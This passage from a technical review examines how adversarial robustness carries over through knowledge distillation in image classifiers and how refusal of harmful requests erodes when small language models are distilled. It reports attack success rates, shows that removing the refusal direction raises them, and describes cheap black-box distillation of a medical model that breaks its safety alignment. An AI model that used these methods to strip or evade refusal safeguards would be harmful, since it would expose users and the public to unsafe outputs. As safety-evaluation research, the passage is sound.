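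*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the measured attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. If precision is 90% on the parent and 50% on the variant, measured ASRs of 5% and 8% become 4.5% and 4.0%, which makes the variant look more robust than the parent instead of less. This correction omits harmful answers the judge missed. To estimate those, people need to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them.

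## Distilling a robust image classifier

Researchers have studied inherited robustness most thoroughly in image classifiers, because they can hold every attack to the same limit on pixel changes. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255. A student with a twentieth of its teacher's parameters can reach about nine tenths of the teacher's robust accuracy, but only if the developer picks a suitable teacher and also trains the student against attacks.

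### Distillation on clean images

The approach that takes the least computation is to train a large network adversarially and then distill it on ordinary, unattacked images. On a single graphics card, Goldblum and colleagues took about 5 hours to distill a MobileNetV2 this way and 41 hours to train the same network adversarially. If the method worked reliably, developers could use one robust teacher to train any number of small students, with little extra computation for each.

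Students kept very different shares of their teachers' robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 kept 86% of a ResNet18 teacher's but only 12% of a WideResNet teacher's, and on CIFAR-100 it kept 5%. The two CIFAR-10 teachers were about equally robust, so a teacher's robust accuracy is a poor predictor of how much a student will keep. Another WideResNet, trained with TRADES, had a robust accuracy of 56.6%, and its student had 21.7%, or 38% of the teacher's. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that rewards accuracy on clean images and, separately, agreement between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

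The student's size explains little of the lost robustness. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled the ResNet18 into a new ResNet18, the student reached 40.1% robust accuracy, barely more than MobileNetV2, which has a fifth of the parameters.

The true labels matter much more. The usual distillation loss mixes the teacher's soft labels with the true ones, but Goldblum and colleagues left the true labels out of their main experiments. When they put them back, the ResNet18's student quickly lost its robustness:

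| Weight on the true labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| 1% | 82.9% | 28.4% |
| 5% | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 2.7% |

The teacher labels only 76.5% of clean images correctly, so a student that reaches 92% is probably using patterns that the teacher was trained to ignore because small perturbations can alter them. The first WideResNet's student seems to have done the same even without true labels, since its clean accuracy was eight points above its teacher's. Higher clean accuracy than a robust teacher's is therefore a warning sign that the student may be less robust.

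This helps explain an apparent disagreement. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) concludes that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. Shao and colleagues distilled a TRADES-trained WideResNet with 56.7% robust accuracy into a MobileNetV2 and got 6.0%, whereas Goldblum and colleagues got 21.7% from a similar pair. But Shao and colleagues gave the true labels half the weight. They also used a temperature of 1 instead of 30, which mattered little when Goldblum and colleagues varied it (35.4% against 38.2%).

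A student trained without the true labels can still lose most of its teacher's robustness. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) distilled a seven-layer network into another of the same design, using only the teacher's soft labels on clean images. Robust accuracy fell from 42.5% in the teacher to 0.5% in the student, and from 72.4% to 30.7% with a smaller perturbation budget of 2/255. They used AutoAttack, which did not exist when Goldblum and colleagues ran their 20-step gradient attack, so Goldblum's 38.2% may be somewhat too high.

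Training the student on more images helps a little. The ResNet18's student reached 32.1% with no data augmentation and 38.2% with random flips and crops, since each altered copy gives the student another input on which to match its teacher. But adding images that fooled the teacher raised the result by only another 0.1 percentage points, so a developer cannot fix clean distillation just by choosing harder inputs in advance.

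### Matching the teacher's gradients

Clean distillation controls the student's output at each training image but not how that output changes nearby, which is what an attacker exploits. Shao and colleagues add a term to the loss that makes the student react to small changes as its teacher does:

$$\lambda_1\,\ell(q_\theta(x),y)+\lambda_2T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^T(x)\,\|\,q^T_\theta(x)\big)+\lambda_3\big\|\nabla_x\ell(q_\theta(x),y)-\nabla_x\ell(p(x),y)\big\|_2$$

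As before, p is the teacher's output and q<sub>θ</sub> the student's, and the λs set the weight of each term. The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>ℓ gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The last term is zero if both networks have the same gradient, so that the same small changes would raise both losses equally. Computing this term doesn't require a search for adversarial examples, so the method takes much less computation than adversarial training.

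On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Shao and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet50 into a ResNet18. The teacher scored 59.4% under a 40-step attack with a budget of 0.003 (about 0.8/255), while the student scored 1.5% after standard distillation. Gradient alignment raised the student's score to 37.5% but lowered its clean accuracy from 66% to 54%. Under AutoAttack, the aligned student kept 75% of its teacher's robust accuracy at this budget but only 13% at 0.01 (about 2.6/255). This decline is not surprising, because a gradient only describes how a model behaves very close to an image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, alignment raised the student's robust accuracy from 6.0% to 17.8%, still far below the teacher's 56.7%.

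A vision transformer teacher with no adversarial training scored 6.0% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.003, while its ResNet18 student scored 25.0%. The student cannot have inherited robustness that its teacher lacked, so some of the gain must come from the alignment term itself, which makes the student less sensitive to small changes.

Shao and colleagues also prove that, in ideal conditions, the student is at least as robust as its teacher. They assume a perfect student, whose loss is exactly zero on every training example, and local linearity, which means that each network behaves as a linear function throughout the region where the teacher's answer is constant. The argument then takes three steps:

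1. Because the loss is zero, student and teacher have the same output and the same gradient at the training image.
2. A linear function is fixed by its value and gradient at one point, so the two networks agree on every perturbed image in the region.
3. The teacher's answer does not change anywhere in that region, so neither does the student's.

Real students, especially small ones, have losses well above zero, and real networks are linear only within regions that may be much smaller than the attacker's budget. The guarantee also covers only the training images. Even under its own assumptions, the proof has gaps. The added term compares the gradient of the loss, which is a weighted sum of one gradient per class. With three or more classes, two networks can have the same sum but different per-class gradients, and Shao and colleagues rule this out without giving a reason. Zero loss on the true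 label would also require a probability of exactly 1, where the gradient is zero in both networks and the added term has nothing to align.

A second result, which needs neither assumption, bounds the difference between the two networks' losses under attack by the sum of their losses on the clean image, a term proportional to the gradient mismatch, and a measure of how far each network departs from linearity. For the CIFAR-10 students at 8/255, the student's departure from linearity averaged 10.3 after standard distillation and 4.9 with alignment. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about a student's accuracy, though it ranks the methods in roughly the right order.

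### Distillation under attack

Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), the method of Goldblum and colleagues, puts the attack back into the student's training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}(x)\,\|\,q_\theta^{T}(x+\delta_\theta)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(q_\theta(x),y\big)\right]$$

$$\delta_\theta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(q_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

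The only change from the ordinary distillation loss is that the student's input now contains the perturbation δ<sub>θ</sub>, while the teacher's input stays clean. If the teacher gives a clean photograph 70% "cat" and 20% "dog", the student has to give about the same answer while someone is attacking it. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the teacher on the clean training images and store its outputs.
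2. Attack the current student on each image in a batch. The attack is projected gradient descent, with ten steps of 2/255 that raise the loss on the true label.
3. Compare the student's output on the attacked image with the teacher's stored output on the clean one.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the difference, then move to the next batch. The full training makes 200 passes through the data.

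Most of an ARD student's robustness comes from the adversarial training done during distillation rather than from the teacher. A MobileNetV2 student reached 50.2% robust accuracy, more than the 44.5% of its ResNet18 teacher. The same MobileNetV2 reached 46.9% with adversarial training and no teacher, so the teacher added about three points. Goldblum and colleagues also ran ARD with a non-robust ResNet18 as the teacher, and the student still reached 44.6%.

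A robust teacher's soft labels still make that training more effective. Distilling the robust ResNet18 into a network of the same design raised robust accuracy from 44.5% to 51.2%. On CIFAR-100, the MobileNetV2 student reached 27.6%, compared with 22.8% from adversarial training alone and 28.4% for its WideResNet teacher. When the teacher was the TRADES-trained WideResNet, the ARD student kept 89% of the teacher's robust accuracy, compared with 38% under clean distillation. Goldblum and colleagues also attacked this student with 1,000 steps, or with 100 random restarts, and its robust accuracy stayed at about 50%, so the high score was not due to a weak 20-step attack in the original test.

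True labels reduce robustness here too. Giving them 5% of the weight lowered the same student's robust accuracy from 50.4% to 46.3% while raising its clean accuracy by two points. When Shao and colleagues gave them half the weight, ARD reached only 20.7%, and they note that it does better without the true labels.

ARD takes as long as adversarial training, about 41 hours in this case. A faster version uses each gradient computation twice, once to strengthen the attack and once to update the student. It took 5 hours, the same as clean distillation, and reached 37.1%. An equally accelerated form of adversarial training reached 23.1%.

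### Changes to the attack and the target

Later methods keep ARD's two nested steps but change the inner step, which builds the attack, or the outer step, which sets the target the student is trained to match.

RSLAD uses the teacher's soft labels instead of true labels, both to generate attacks and to train the student. It searches for the altered image on which the student's output differs most from the teacher's output on the clean image. The student then learns to match that teacher output on both the clean and the attacked image. In the version that Melis and colleagues tested, the attacked image has five sixths of the weight.

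A robust teacher can still be wrong on images built to fool a different network, so IAD changes the outer step to estimate how reliable the teacher is under attack and give its labels less weight where it seems unreliable.

AdaAD searches for the perturbed image on which teacher and student disagree most, then trains the student to match the teacher on that image. Every step of the search needs a gradient through the large teacher network, so the developer can no longer store the teacher's outputs in advance.

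In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran these methods with one teacher, a WideResNet with 54.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own method, CGARD, searches jointly for two altered versions of each image. One misleads the student, and the other keeps the teacher at least as confident in the right answer as it was on the original image. CGARD then trains the student so that its output on the misleading image matches the teacher's outputs on both.

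| Training method | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, no teacher | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 50.0% | 47.1% |
| ARD | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| IAD | 50.1% | 48.1% |
| RSLAD | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| AdaAD | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| CGARD | 52.5% | 50.9% |

Squeeze training is a newer form of adversarial training, and the teacher was trained with it too. For ResNet-18, it did as well as ARD without using a teacher. The best distilled students kept 97% and 94% of the teacher's robust accuracy, but they were only 2.5 and 3.7 points ahead of squeeze training. The gaps between the newest methods are even smaller. With 10,000 test images, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about one point, and Li and colleagues report one score per method without a range. A developer who already uses RSLAD or AdaAD would gain little from switching to another loss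 and much more from choosing the right teacher.

### When a stronger teacher makes a weaker student

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) distilled 15 teachers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, each into a ResNet-18 with six methods. With RSLAD, the strongest teacher, which scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, produced a student that scored 44.07%, while a teacher that scored 56.94% produced one that scored 52.21%. Training with TRADES and no teacher gave 46.46%, which was also better than distilling the strongest teacher with RSLAD.

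The table gives six of the 15 teachers. In the names, the first number is the network's depth and the second its width.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's robust accuracy | Transferable samples | Student's robust accuracy, average of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.7% | 20% | 43.2% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 267 million | 70.7% | 37% | 46.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi) | 267 million | 64.2% | 68% | 50.2% |
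| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | 36 million | 63.4% | 15% | 42.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (Chen) | 46 million | 56.9% | 98% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-18 (Sehwag) | 11 million | 55.5% | 37% | 45.4% |

Earlier researchers noticed that students stop improving, and then get worse, as teachers grow stronger. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to the capacity gap between a large teacher and a small student. The table contradicts that explanation. Two teachers with 267 million parameters each produced students whose scores differed by almost four points. The last teacher in the table is the same size as its student, yet that student did worse than a model trained with TRADES alone.

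Lee and Chung found a much better predictor in what they call transferable adversarial samples. Suppose that δ<sub>S</sub> is the perturbation that best fools the student on an image and δ<sub>T</sub> the one that best fools the teacher. The image counts as transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,p(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

An image is transferable if the attack on the student moves the teacher's output closer to its output under its own worst attack than to its clean output. For example, a teacher choosing between cat and dog might give "cat" 90% on the clean image and 50% under its own worst attack. If the attack on the student lowers the teacher's "cat" probability to 60%, the teacher's output has a divergence of 0.31 from the clean output and 0.02 from the worst-attack output, so the image is transferable. If the probability only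 drops to 88%, the divergences are 0.002 and 0.33, and the image isn't transferable.

Across all 15 teachers, the rank correlation between the share of transferable samples and the students' average robust accuracy is 0.98. For the teacher's own robust accuracy it is −0.35, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few teachers. But the 0.98 overstates how useful the share is as a forecast, because Lee and Chung computed it with students they had already distilled, so the share is partly a result of the distillation.

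They trace the damage to overconfident teachers. The measure of confidence is entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. The teachers that failed had low entropy on images that fooled the student. Their soft labels were almost the same as the true labels, so the student lost the benefit of soft labels. Students of such teachers also showed strong robust overfitting, which means that robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. The student of the 73.7% teacher lost 5.4 points between its best epoch and its last, but the student of the 56.9% teacher lost only 0.15.

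To test whether confidence causes the problem, Lee and Chung mixed the true labels into the outputs of a teacher that worked well. The more they mixed in, the more the student's answers under attack depended on which half of the training data it had seen. This instability accompanied overfitting across their experiments.

Their remedy, SAAD, multiplies each image's loss by the teacher's entropy on the attacked image. With ten classes, a teacher that gives 99% to one class and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.08. If it gives that class only 50%, the entropy is 1.79, so the image's loss gets 23 times as much weight. The weighting adds almost no computation because the method already computes the teacher's output.

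With the 73.7% teacher, SAAD raised the ResNet-18 student to 50.3%, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method, and the loss from overfitting fell to 0.9 points. A MobileNetV2 student reached 49.9%. SAAD makes a badly matched teacher usable but not the best choice, because plain RSLAD with the 56.9% teacher gives the ResNet-18 52.2%. With another well-matched teacher, SAAD improved on the best earlier method by only 0.1 points.

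### Images that a small network cannot learn

These experiments show which teachers fail, but not why a teacher's confidence is harmful when the teacher is right. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) argues that the harm comes from training images that the student network cannot learn to classify robustly.

To find such images, they trained 60 models of each network design, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They stopped training each model at its peak robust accuracy, before overfitting set in, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong. They call these images the robustly unlearnable set.

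| Network | Unlearnable images | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3% |

Larger networks learn most of the images that MobileNetV2 fails to learn, so bad labels or damaged pictures cannot explain most of these failures. A large teacher can therefore classify an image correctly, robustly and confidently using features that its student cannot represent.

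Lee and Chung study the consequences in a simplified mathematical model with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each image consists of patches, one containing a signal and the others random noise. In most training images the signal lies along a feature **u**, which the student can learn. In a few it lies along another feature, **v**, which the student cannot learn. Both teachers are robust, and both are confident on images with **u**. The "good" teacher cannot use **v** either, so it gives each class a probability of 50% on images with **v**. The "bad" teacher uses **v** and gives the correct class a probability close to 100%.

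The mechanism follows from the slope of the distillation loss. If m is the student's score for the correct class on the attacked image and m<sub>T</sub> is the teacher's score on the clean one, the slope with respect to m is

$$\sigma(m)-\sigma(m_T),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ turns a score into a probability. On an image with **v**, the student starts near 50%. With the good teacher the slope is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and training leaves the student alone. With the bad teacher it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training keeps pushing the student towards the right answer. The student cannot see **v**, and the only thing left to use is the noise that happens to be in that particular image. Once the student has memorised this noise, an attacker can add a similar pattern to a new image and overpower the signal from **u**.

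By the theorem, the student learns **u** with either teacher, with high probability. Its error under attack on new images with **u** then approaches zero with the good teacher, but is at least about one half with the bad teacher, no better than a coin toss. Adversarial training without a teacher behaves like distillation from the bad teacher, because true labels are always certain. But it also succeeds if every training image contains **u**.

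Much of this depends on simplifications. The student has two layers and an unusual cubic activation function, and the theory assumes it cannot learn **v** at all, whereas a real network may learn a feature partly. Attacks during training can alter only the signal patch. The number of dimensions in each patch must be at least roughly the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10 that would be 2.5 billion, but its images contain only 3,072 values. The theorem allows only a handful of unlearnable images, far fewer than the 18% found for MobileNetV2. The guarantee for the good teacher covers a limited training time, though it is long enough for the bad teacher's student to fail.

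Experiments on real images nevertheless agree with the predictions. Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets in which they replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. As the share grew, robust test accuracy fell sharply for adversarial training and for students of a confident teacher, but stayed stable for students of an uncertain teacher. Their earlier experiments also agree with the theory. Students of the confident WideResNet-28-10 reached 40.8% with ARD and 40.6% with RSLAD, almost the same as the 40.9% that standard adversarial training reached without a teacher.

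### Choosing a teacher

According to the theory, a suitable teacher should be uncertain about the images that the student cannot learn, which a developer can test before distillation. Finding all of these images requires dozens of models, but Lee and Chung found that one adversarially trained reference model gives a good enough approximation of the set. Across a wide range of public models, the entropy of a teacher's predictions on this approximate set correlated strongly and positively with its student's robust accuracy.

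The choice of teacher makes a large difference. Averaged over five distillation methods, students reached 50.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a teacher whose entropy on these images was 1.88, and 40.7% with one whose entropy was 0.06. With the high-entropy teacher, the best and worst methods were only about four points apart.

In practice, the choice can go like this:

1. Train the student's network adversarially without a teacher and keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. This model is also the baseline that distillation has to beat.
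2. Collect the training images that it still gets wrong.
3. Run each candidate teacher on those images under a ten-step attack and average its entropy.
4. Among candidates that are clearly more robust than the baseline, take the one with the highest entropy.
5. Distill it, again keep the best checkpoint, and compare the result with the baseline under AutoAttack.

The robustness requirement in step 4 is necessary because a useless model that gives every class the same probability would have the highest possible entropy. Keeping the best checkpoint is worthwhile with any teacher. Under a 20-step attack, the two groups of students were about 12.5 points apart at the end of training but only about 6 points apart at their peaks. A developer who saves only the last checkpoint may therefore blame the teacher for damage that early stopping would have prevented.

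### How close small networks come to large ones

Even the best small classifiers remain far less robust than the best large ones. These CIFAR-10 results all come from AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network | Parameters | Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | Adversarial training | 73.7% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 12.6 million | Adversarial training with generated images | 58.5% |
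| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Distilled from a WideResNet-34-10 | 53.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | Distilled with CGARD | 50.9% |

The first two are the strongest large model and the strongest small model that Lee and Chung took from RobustBench, which they last accessed in February 2026. The ResNet-18 is the best student in their comparison of 15 teachers. The MobileNetV2 result is from Li and colleagues.

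The most robust small network in the table was trained without distillation, on a large number of images from a generative model, while the distilled students were trained on only the original 50,000. A developer with access to generated images should consider using them before, or together with, a robust teacher. Despite its high retained fraction, the MobileNetV2 is still almost 23 points behind the best large model, which would have been a poor teacher for it.

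### Certified robustness

All the scores above come from attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. A certificate would rule that out. Researchers can certify a classifier with the smoothing method described earlier or with a verifier, a program that searches for a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer.

The simplest kind of verifier uses interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel with the range of values that the attacker could give it and calculates the resulting range at each layer. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. The image is certified if, at the last layer, the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The ranges grow with each layer, so the test often fails on networks that are robust.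 Certified training adds a loss that keeps the ranges narrow, but it usually lowers clean accuracy.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) combined such a loss with distillation from an adversarially trained teacher. The student learned both to match the teacher's internal features and to keep its own ranges narrow. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, adding the teacher raised certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by a point, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.9% to 35.1%, could be due to chance.

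Melis and colleagues instead combined the certified loss with ARD's attacked-student term. Their method reached 65.1% at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255, slightly above earlier methods for the same type of network. SortNet, a network designed to limit how fast its output can change as its input changes, reached 40.4% at 8/255 without a teacher.

The students did not inherit certificates in either experiment. De Palma's verifier could certify the teacher on only 1.2% of test images at 2/255, and Melis and colleagues' verifier could not certify their teachers on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher passes on accuracy and resistance to actual attacks, while the certified loss makes the student's robustness provable. Teacher and student were the same size in both experiments, so neither experiment shows that certified robustness survives compression.

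*Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) comes closer to showing that a student can inherit robustness, because its teacher is certifiably robust. It uses a ResNet110 trained for randomized smoothing to train several newer classifiers, which reach similar certified robustness in a fraction of the usual training time. Smoothing is a favourable case for distillation because its certificates depend only on a classifier's average behaviour under random noise. The method was meant to save training time rather than shrink the model, and each new classifier must still be certified separately.

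## Distilling a language model for ability: what happens to refusal

Developers usually distill a language model to pass on a skill, such as solving mathematics problems or answering medical questions. The training examples seldom include harmful requests, so they contain few of the teacher's refusals. How the student responds to such requests after distillation depends largely on how it responded to them before.

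Some students start as chat models that already refuse harmful requests, and distillation may weaken that behaviour. Others start as pretrained models, which have had no training in refusal. If a pretrained model answers harmful requests after distillation, it has not lost robustness, but it is as unsafe to release as a chat model that has.

### Students that already refuse

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small chat models from larger teachers in the same family: LLaMA-3.2-3B from an 8B model, Gemma-2-2B from a 9B model and Qwen2.5-3B from a 7B model. The training data were 11,435 examples from Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions with human-written answers. One example is a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. The loss gave equal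 weight to the human answer and the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

The experiment varied only the prompt template, which is the text that surrounds each instruction. It was either a chat template, which has special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, or a plain template, which has ordinary headings for the instruction and the response. Budathoki and colleagues then tested every student with the chat template, which a deployed assistant would use.

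The study used four sets of harmful requests. The two largest effects appeared on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 requests in 44 categories, and HarmBench, for which a language model wrote 1,600 prompts about 320 harmful behaviours. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. The task score measures how much a student's answers to ordinary instructions overlap with reference answers.

| Student | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Task score |
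|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, original | 3.0 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| LLaMA, plain template | 3.1 | 6.0 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA, chat template | 5.0 | 8.8 | 30.9 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma, original | 0.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma, plain template | 0.0 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| Gemma, chat template | 4.0 | 6.5 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, original | 0.0 | 2.8 | 36.3 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
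| Qwen, plain template | 1.1 | 3.3 | 34.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, chat template | 5.9 | 11.0 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 |

With the chat template, every student became less safe on every benchmark. Gemma's attack success rate (ASR) on SORRY-Bench rose by 35.32 points with the chat template and 3.14 with the plain one. LLaMA's ASR on HarmBench rose by 27.57 and 17.63 points respectively. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. For instance, LLaMA's rise of about four points on SORRY-Bench is too small to confirm with 440 prompts, unless most of the results that changed did so in the same direction.

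The student whose refusal weakened most also differs between benchmarks. LLaMA showed almost no loss of refusal on SORRY-Bench, but its HarmBench ASR more than tripled. A developer therefore needs to test on at least two sets of harmful requests before concluding that distillation left refusal intact.

### Testing in the other format

The plain template looks like an easy fix, and Budathoki and colleagues suggest using it for training while keeping the chat template for deployment. It costs some task performance. It also means that the students were tested in a format they had not trained on, where any change in their behaviour would be smaller. When Budathoki and colleagues put the SORRY-Bench requests in the plain template instead, much of the apparent protection disappeared:

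| Student | Format of the test | Original | Distilled with plain template | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Chat | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| LLaMA | Plain | 35.2% | 50.6% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | Chat | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma | Plain | 19.9% | 41.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen | Chat | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen | Plain | 44.9% | 57.7% | 54.1% |

Under plain prompts, distillation with the plain template raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 13 to 21 points, and Qwen did worse than after distillation with the chat template. So the plain template kept much of the damage from appearing in the prompt format used by the main test, but it did not prevent the damage.

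How much this matters depends on who controls the chat template. A company that runs the model on its own servers can wrap every user's message in the template. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out, and the developer of a phone app may do so by accident.

Mixing the two templates is a possible compromise, but the results differ by model. When half of Gemma's training examples used the chat template, its task performance was 29.6, close to the 30.2 it reached with the chat template alone, but its SORRY-Bench ASR was already 38.9%. With the same mixture, LLaMA's HarmBench ASR was 23.1%, lower than with either template alone.

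### Separating the teacher's template from the student's

In the main experiment, teacher and student always read the same template. To find out which of the two mattered, Budathoki and colleagues varied them independently. The most informative results are LLaMA's on HarmBench and Gemma's on SORRY-Bench:

| Student's template | Teacher's template | LLaMA, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
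| Before distillation | | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Plain | Chat | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Chat | Plain | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

ASR rises sharply only when both the teacher and the student use the chat template, as Budathoki and colleagues note. They still conclude that the student's template is the main cause, because using the chat template for the teacher alone does no harm, while using it for the student alone does a little. The table doesn't support that ranking. When the teacher uses the plain template, switching the student from plain to chat lowers ASR in both columns. When the student uses the chat template, switching the teacher from plain to chat raises Gemma's ASR by 33 points, about as much as switching the student does when the teacher uses chat.

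LLaMA's 29.8% ASR is harder to explain, since neither model used the chat template in that run. It may be peculiar to one configuration. When Budathoki and colleagues replaced the loss with reverse KL, which swaps the roles of teacher and student in the divergence, the same combination of templates gave an ASR of 12.6%, and a mixture of both divergences gave 12.5%. Removing the markers for the start and end of the text from the test prompts lowered the original run's ASR to 17.5%, close to the undistilled model's 16.4% under the same change. Until someone has repeated the run with several random seeds, a developer should not assume that the plain template raises LLaMA's ASR by 17 points, or that it has no effect.

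The safety of the two mixed combinations also has more than one explanation. The students may simply have learned less, because a teacher that reads different text from its student may give a less useful signal. Task scores for these students would help settle this, but the comparison includes only their attack success rates.

Another possibility is that the teachers had become less safe. Budathoki and colleagues label the teachers in their task results as fine-tuned, and the LLaMA teacher's task score is 30.4, against 20.2 for the original 8B chat model. In a separate test, fine-tuning the 9B Gemma with the chat template raised its SORRY-Bench ASR from 12.1% to 46.4%, while the plain template left it at 12.6%. If the Gemma student was distilled from such a model, some of the student's 35-point rise may have come from the teacher. Testing the original teacher would not have revealed this,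 so the evaluator needs to test the teacher that produced the training signal.

### The refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the students. Earlier interpretability research found that chat models represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests largely along one direction in their internal activations, and that this direction controls refusal. To estimate it at layer ℓ, one averages the activations for harmful prompts, subtracts the average for harmless ones and scales the result to length 1:

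$$r_\ell=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{\text{harm}}]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{\text{safe}}]}{\big\|\mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{\text{harm}}]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{\text{safe}}]\big\|_2}$$

Here h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of numbers that the layer computes for a prompt. The harmful prompts came from SORRY-Bench and the harmless ones from Dolly. Two measurements compare each student with its original. The first, cosine similarity, is 1 if the student's direction is the same as the original's and 0 if the two are at right angles. The second, the projection gap, is how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the model's own direction.

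| Student | Cosine similarity to original | Projection gap (original) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, chat template | 0.53 | 175.6 (368.8) |
| Gemma, plain template | 0.99 | 355.8 (368.8) |
| LLaMA, chat template | 0.75 | 18.5 (20.4) |
| LLaMA, plain template | 0.97 | 20.9 (20.4) |
| Qwen, chat template | 0.54 | 83.2 (118.5) |
| Qwen, plain template | 0.99 | 110.7 (118.5) |

Distillation with the chat template rotated Gemma's refusal direction by 58 degrees and halved its gap, which is consistent with the large loss of refusal. Distillation with the plain template barely moved LLaMA's refusal direction and slightly increased its gap, yet LLaMA's HarmBench attack success rate more than doubled. A developer therefore can't use a nearly unchanged refusal direction as evidence that refusal survived.

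The gap is the distance between two averages, one for harmful prompts and one for Dolly prompts, so it can also shrink when only the Dolly average moves. Chat-template training would probably move that average, because the students trained on Dolly. Harmless prompts from an unrelated dataset would make a cleaner test.

Intervening on the direction gives better evidence that it matters, though the tests used only 40 prompts. Removing it from the chat-template students raised ASR from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. Refusal in those students evidently still depended on the direction, so distillation had weakened refusal without eliminating it. LLaMA's ASR fell from 35% to 20%, but nine of its 40 answers were repetitive or off-topic, up from one before the removal, and the judge counted such answers as safe.

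Adding the original model's direction to the plain-template students lowered ASR in all three families. It would have been more informative to add it to the chat-template students, which had lost more of it, and to check that they still answered harmless questions.

### Students that never learned to refuse

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained an off-the-shelf LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of its answers for about $12. The training data contained no safety labels and no examples marked as refusals. Jahan and Sun then gave 50 handwritten harmful medical requests to Meditron-7B, the original LLaMA-3 8B and the distilled model, and had an automated judge label the answers.

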